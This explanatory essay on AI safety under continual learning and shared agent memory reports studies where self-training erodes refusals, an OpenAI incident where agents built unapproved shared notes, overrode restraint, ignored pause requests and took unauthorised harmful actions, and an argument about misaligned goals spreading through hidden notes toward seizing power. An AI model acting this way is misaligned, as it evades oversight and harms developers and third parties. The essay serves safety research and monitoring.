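| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | Not tested | 64.8 → 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | Not tested | 66.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 | 54.0 → 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 | 54.8 → 78.6 |

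Every model became better at mathematics and less safe on every safety test. A 4.5-point drop on HarmBench is only 18 requests and could by itself be chance, but the drops on SALAD-Bench are far too large to be chance. The smaller coding model went from refusing about 50 of the 160 requests for malware to refusing one.

To see when the decline happened, Shao and colleagues repeated the self-training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. Safety trended downward throughout. Their customer-service agent with a memory, by contrast, behaved well for 50 conversations and then suddenly got worse.

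Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the puzzles and solutions. They then trained the original 7-billion-weight coding model on the correct solutions from its self-training, using them as ordinary demonstrations. Its HarmBench score fell to 52.3, lower than the 63.5 it reached after self-training. Harmless data was therefore enough to weaken the model's safety, with or without reinforcement learning. They suspect that optimising for ability caused the decline, which fits earlier research on fine-tuning with harmless data, but they call the experiment preliminary.

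An agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing showed the same pattern after training itself on tasks chosen from its recent failures. Its success rate on tasks in one programming tool rose from 13.0 to 40.5 per cent, but its rate of completing unsafe actions also rose, from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. After self-training, it went ahead with a request it had previously refused, to put a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten people on social media.

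These were small models with weak safeguards. Two of the four Qwen models were only pretrained, so their safe replies owed little to the kind of post-training a commercial assistant receives. The self-training also included no safety material, which a company would normally mix in. The figures therefore don't indicate how fast a commercial agent would decline, but they are evidence against the claim that habits from earlier training will simply persist while a system improves itself.

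### Tests for a model that keeps changing

Stephanie Chan, who led the 2022 experiments on learning from handwritten characters, discusses safety testing in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she first gave in 2025. She argues that the safety report released with a new model describes it at a single point in time, so the results may no longer hold if the weights change, and that the tests cost too much to run continuously. In her summary of a 2026 talk, Chan again says that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single, static model.

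In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would make 720,000 new versions a day. Also, if the same tests are run repeatedly and the results feed back into learning, even indirectly, the model may adapt to the tests and behave no better elsewhere.

Chan thinks some methods might still work when a model's weights change after release. Monitors that run while a model is in use don't depend on a test before release, and the ones that need the least computation inspect the model's internal activity. Another method checks whether behaviour stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws change. For the laboratory's agent, a tester could present the same destructive command under the names "erase" and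 "reconcile" and see whether the agent asks before running it both times. Chan adds that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they aren't sufficient even for today's models.

She also suggests a remedy inside the model. A learning system might keep a core of values nearly fixed and update the rest. People similarly hold some beliefs, such as the rules of logic, much more tightly than others, and adjust the looser ones when experience surprises them.

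### Whether notes could be enough

How much this matters depends on whether useful learning has to go into the weights. Steven Byrnes thinks it does. He doubts that language models can do open-ended learning, meaning founding new fields and then building further fields on them. If they can, he argues in a passage that Subramani and colleagues quote, they will need new weights, because models handle a large body of interrelated ideas badly when it is absent from pretraining and exists only in the context. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he argues that a model can't rely on notes to itself instead, because its understanding has to be in the weights.

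Others expect models to learn a lot in deployment through text. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, by HunterJay, proposes training models to write good memories and use them well. The reward would depend on performance in later tasks, both similar and dissimilar, so that the model learns when a memory applies. It would also include a penalty for length. The proposal is untested, and HunterJay sees a risk that the penalty would produce dense notes that people can't follow.

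Longer contexts would help as well. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and ten billion would hold eight months. About 40 million tokens might hold several months of work if text and audio capture enough of it.

Subramani and colleagues take a middle position. They think readable, bounded updates may be enough for most office jobs, but that the hardest research, such as work on cancer, might need unbounded changes to the weights. If so, the systems that learn the most would also be the hardest to inspect, and we could infer little about them from the good results on memory files, which an owner can read and restore.

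### Alignment training that continues too

A defender of the argument from training feedback can reply that if ability training continues after release, alignment training can too. Subramani and colleagues suggest that a company could give a model a small amount of character training every day before redeploying it. Cursor has shown that a company can train, test and release a large model in a five-hour cycle. This answers Chan's objection that alignment by reinforcement learning is too expensive to repeat, at least for one model shared by many users.

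Such a course would also partly avoid the problem of private data, because the developer could use its own training material. A hospital's agent could take the course without the developer seeing any hospital records. But the course could address only faults the developer already knew about or happened to cover.

Shao and colleagues tested corrective training on a small scale. After self-training had lowered one model's HarmBench score from 64.0 to 59.5, they trained it on 1,000 pairs of safe and less safe replies, which raised the score to 62.75 and recovered about 70 per cent of the loss. If every cycle of learning and correction had the same result, the model would lose 1.25 points each time, or 12.5 after ten cycles. Longer corrective training might recover the whole loss, and mixing the two kinds of training might prevent it. OpenAI's experiment with 5 per cent of alignment data, described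 earlier, suggests that mixing could work, though it took place before release. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth essay in the sequence, calls for stronger protection through character training that is hard to override even by direct fine-tuning.

Few people yet use AI systems whose weights change after release. The main models from Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed weights between releases, and their products learn across sessions through notes and other stored records. Cursor's live training is the clearest commercial example of weights changing through use, but it is uncertain whether it continues under the company's new owner. Test-time training is mostly research, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues published their code, so anyone with a few hundred dollars can update an open model's weights on a problem of their choice. Subramani and colleagues expect companies to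 keep agents with unbounded, opaque updates mainly for internal use and to release tested snapshots, unless competition from freely available models pushes them to release the agents themselves.

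## Knowledge passed between agents

An agent's notes usually serve the user or project that produced them. People also learn from strangers, which is much of what made human culture powerful. Some AI products now let agents do something similar by storing what one agent learns where others can build on it.

These stores differ in how fully they provide Byrnes's three ingredients of culture: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without a fixed end point.

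### Instruction files and common memory

The simplest shared store is a text file. Claude Code can divide a job among several agents, which share an instruction file called CLAUDE.md. Subramani and colleagues count this file as an early form of shared memory. Users write such files, so people generate and select most of the knowledge in them. The amount of knowledge they can accumulate is also limited, because a longer file leaves each agent less room in its context for the task.

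GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, gives agents a larger part. Its Copilot assistant includes an agent that writes code, one that reviews it and one that works from the command line. According to GitHub (2026), an agent that discovers something likely to matter later can store it as a short memory, with references to the lines of code that support it. Before another agent uses the memory, it reads those lines to check that they still support it. For example, if the coding agent has noted that two files must have the same version number, the review agent can flag a change that updates only one of them.

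This check selects for accuracy, which is only part of what makes a memory worth following. For example, a memory of a command for skipping the project's safety tests would pass as long as the command exists.

Each memory applies to one project and expires after 28 days, according to GitHub. If agents store five memories a day, the total levels off at 140. Agents can make what they learn last longer by writing it into the code. Copilot Memory has been on by default for individual subscribers since March 2026, and a project's owners can review and delete its memories, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

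### Skill libraries

Skill files spread more widely because anyone can publish one. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes a collection of more than a million open-source skills. The collection's size shows that people and agents create and share many skills, but not that they improve on one another's work.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, built a library with all three ingredients. They simulated eight users whose OpenClaw agents worked on benchmark tasks for six days and drew on the same skills. Every night, the system did four things:

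1. It grouped the day's sessions by the skill the agents had used.
2. An AI agent compared the successes with the failures and then revised the skill, wrote a new one or changed nothing.
3. The system ran the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day and kept the new one only if it did better.
4. It sent the accepted versions to all eight users for the next morning.

Pooling sessions across users gives the system evidence that no single user's sessions contain. If a skill works for one user and fails for another, comparing the two sessions helps show what the skill lacks.

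Scores rose in all four categories that Ma and colleagues report, but nearly all the clear progress came on the first night. On tasks such as summarising messages, the score rose from 54.0 to 60.3 per cent on the second day and stayed there because the system rejected every later revision. The score on search tasks rose from 22.7 to 30.0 per cent on the second day and to 34.6 on the fourth, but the second rise followed a night when the system only retested the same skills and the library didn't change. A late rise in the safety category, from 24 to 32 per cent, also followed such a night. The published scores carry forward the best result so far, so they can't fall, and a lucky retest counts as an improvement.

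A smaller test suggests why improvement might stop early. After one round of revision, the score for saving a report rose from 28.3 to 100 per cent, because the agent had lacked only facts such as where to put the file and in what format. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1 to 48.0. A workplace has a limited number of such facts, and once the library contains them, agents have less to teach one another. Ma and colleagues expect more users and more time to produce further gains, and six days is too short to rule that out.

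Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSmith*, try to get more out of the limited space in an agent's context. Their system divides that space by replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary theory in which a variant's share grows when it does better than average. In its simplest form,

new share = old share × benefit of the skill ÷ average benefit

A skill that has 10 per cent of the space and 1.5 times the average benefit would get 15 per cent. The system estimates the benefits by hiding skills at random and comparing the results. It also moves reusable steps from skills into tools, which frees space for other skills. This raised scores by up to 10.2 percentage points over an earlier method on one benchmark, so context size may limit accumulation less than it first appears to.

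Selecting skills by how well agents do their tasks has the same weakness as rewarding only the outcome. Ma and colleagues' nightly test compares task success and stability, so it could accept a skill that leaves out a request for confirmation, and sharing that skill would spread the fault. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), a study of how developers design such systems, warns that a local fix can suit only one task or cause failures across many agents. If the note that "reconcile" was allowed entered a library used by fifty laboratories, all their agents could act on a permission that one scientist gave for one spoiled batch.

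### Notes between separate runs at OpenAI

In 2026, agents at OpenAI built a shared store of notes that nobody had approved. The company intended agents in separate runs to work alone, but in May one agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Later agents found such notes, answered them and added their own. In early July, staff incidentally cleared the notes while making repairs, but agents began a new set within days. A team had noticed some of this in late May, yet the leaders who handled the July repairs did not know about the notes. OpenAI worked out the extent of the notes only after an alert on 19 July, by which time agents had taken harmful actions that no person had directed. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, was among those affected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account.

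The May notes came from reinforcement learning runs, while the July notes came from evaluations, which don't change a model's weights. OpenAI states in its technical report that the model most involved "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration, among other capabilities". OpenAI also trains its models to exchange information through an official tool. It believes the models began sharing without approval by generalising from that training, and it found that rewards then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply.

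Outside investigators have not checked the claim that training reinforced the agents' use of the notes, so it rests on OpenAI's own review. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and the earlier training runs were outside their scope. Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) makes the same claim, but it draws on the two published reports.

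### Escape from training or obedience to it

Patel calls the successive groups of agents civilisations, and the July group had much of what culture needs. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would have underestimated what they could do together.

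The agents were worse at selecting good ideas. Many of them already had a correct answer to their task, but they had read a published paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's grader did not check that. The belief spread through the notes, and the group based much of its work on it for days without improving anyone's score.

This case supports both sides of the argument about training feedback. Knowledge built up outside the weights and across separate runs without the people responsible noticing, which is close to what Soares's side fears. But training had, at least in some cases, rewarded the agents' persistence, their readiness to help one another and their search for unintended ways to score well.

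After staff cleared the notes in July, agents began leaving new ones within days. These agents were running a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier notes existed. This suggests that the weights preserved the habit of sharing even though the notes were gone. The evidence isn't conclusive, because agents stuck on impossible tasks might have thought of leaving notes anyway.

At OpenAI, the evidence better fits agents following the wrong training than agents escaping their training, so the main failure was in the disposition step. In an escape, growing shared knowledge would have undone good habits that the agents had reliably shown before. Better rewards can correct a badly trained habit, but fixing an escape would require developers to control what agents pass on.

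One agent reasoned that it should not take an unauthorised action, and it paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as permission. The message overcame some of the restraint that the first agent had learned in training. Other agents read the notes, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active at the height of the episode quickly joined the group's main unauthorised project.

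OpenAI ran these evaluations without its usual product safeguards, and no model had ever solved many of the tasks that agents discussed, so the figures don't show how customers' agents behave. In later preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to misbehave in this way fell more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and harness of OpenAI's products.

### Goals that promote their own spread

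Most notes don't lead agents to copy them, but Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) that some goals would. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to give later agents the same goal, so that they can continue its work. An agent with a bad habit, such as skipping tests, has no such reason. So if both appear in a shared memory, the long-term goal is more likely to spread, and Mallen thinks most goals of this kind are dangerous.

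In his example, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory that people can't read, so that later instances will care more. The concern begins as a rare and perhaps defensible opinion, but it could eventually become strong enough to motivate the AI to take power from the company.

A rare goal could overtake a common habit if the goal motivates agents to pass it on. Suppose a shared memory contains 1,000 notes that encourage a bad habit and one note that promotes such a goal. Each habit note leads to an average of 0.8 similar notes in the next round of work, and each goal note leads to an average of 1.2. After 20 rounds, about 12 notes encourage the habit and 38 promote the goal. A test before the first round would almost certainly have missed the goal.

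In October, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) reported in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that a misaligned goal could pass from one agent to a later one through notes. They gave the first agent the goal through its instructions, which the later agent did not have. The later agent acted on the goal in 58 per cent of runs when the instructions stated it, and in 18 per cent when they described only values.

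In the 2026 Redwood Research essay *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen calls such spread the most plausible near-term way for an AI to end up consistently working against its developer. A model that acquires such goals in deployment doesn't have to hide them through most of its training and testing, as a model that acquired them in training would. Mallen's closest real example is a period when xAI's Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X, which he describes as a stray trait that spread during deployment.

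Mallen then looked at what companies had published about the risks of particular models. Only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading during deployment. He thought its analysis was largely good, but the report's overall conclusions did not mention the problem. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the general risk of losing control of the model but left out this route. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 also omitted it, though it gave useful evidence about monitoring. He found no substantive analysis of loss of control in Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 3.1 or xAI's on Grok 4.1. Mallen wants companies to assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout deployment, rather than assume they do. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* describes a test of several routes of spread that its author is building with researchers at the UK's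 AI Security Institute.

### Short plans and readable notes

Mallen called the danger speculative in 2025, when he knew of no clear example. In 2026 he still thought it quite unlikely with current systems, because they are unreliable, bad at acting unnoticed and bad at long-term planning. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not worrying about Mythos.

The agents at OpenAI had some of these weaknesses. They interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Most of them were trying to pass an evaluation, a goal that ended with their runs, and the group's activity dropped sharply on 13 July after many runs had ended. A few agents, however, started to gather whatever might be useful to the group, which is closer to the influence-seeking that Mallen describes. He expects better planning and reliability to remove these reasons for reassurance soon, and doesn't think a clean record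 with weaker models would be much evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

Keeping notes readable may be a more lasting protection, since people or monitoring software can find a worrying goal in them and delete it. Mallen also suggests keeping several separate memories, clearing them periodically and checking whether agents refer to some notes unusually often. A copy of the model with no access to the shared memory could monitor the agents, since a goal that spread through the memory would not reach it. But it might miss bad actions that make sense only to someone who knows what the memory contains.

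Plain text is also easy to copy. Subramani and colleagues cite a scenario in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents from them, without needing to steal a model's weights.

OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but did not run it on the July evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the most serious actions. It now requires such monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model of that ability or higher in training or evaluation. It is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stop safely when a task is impossible.
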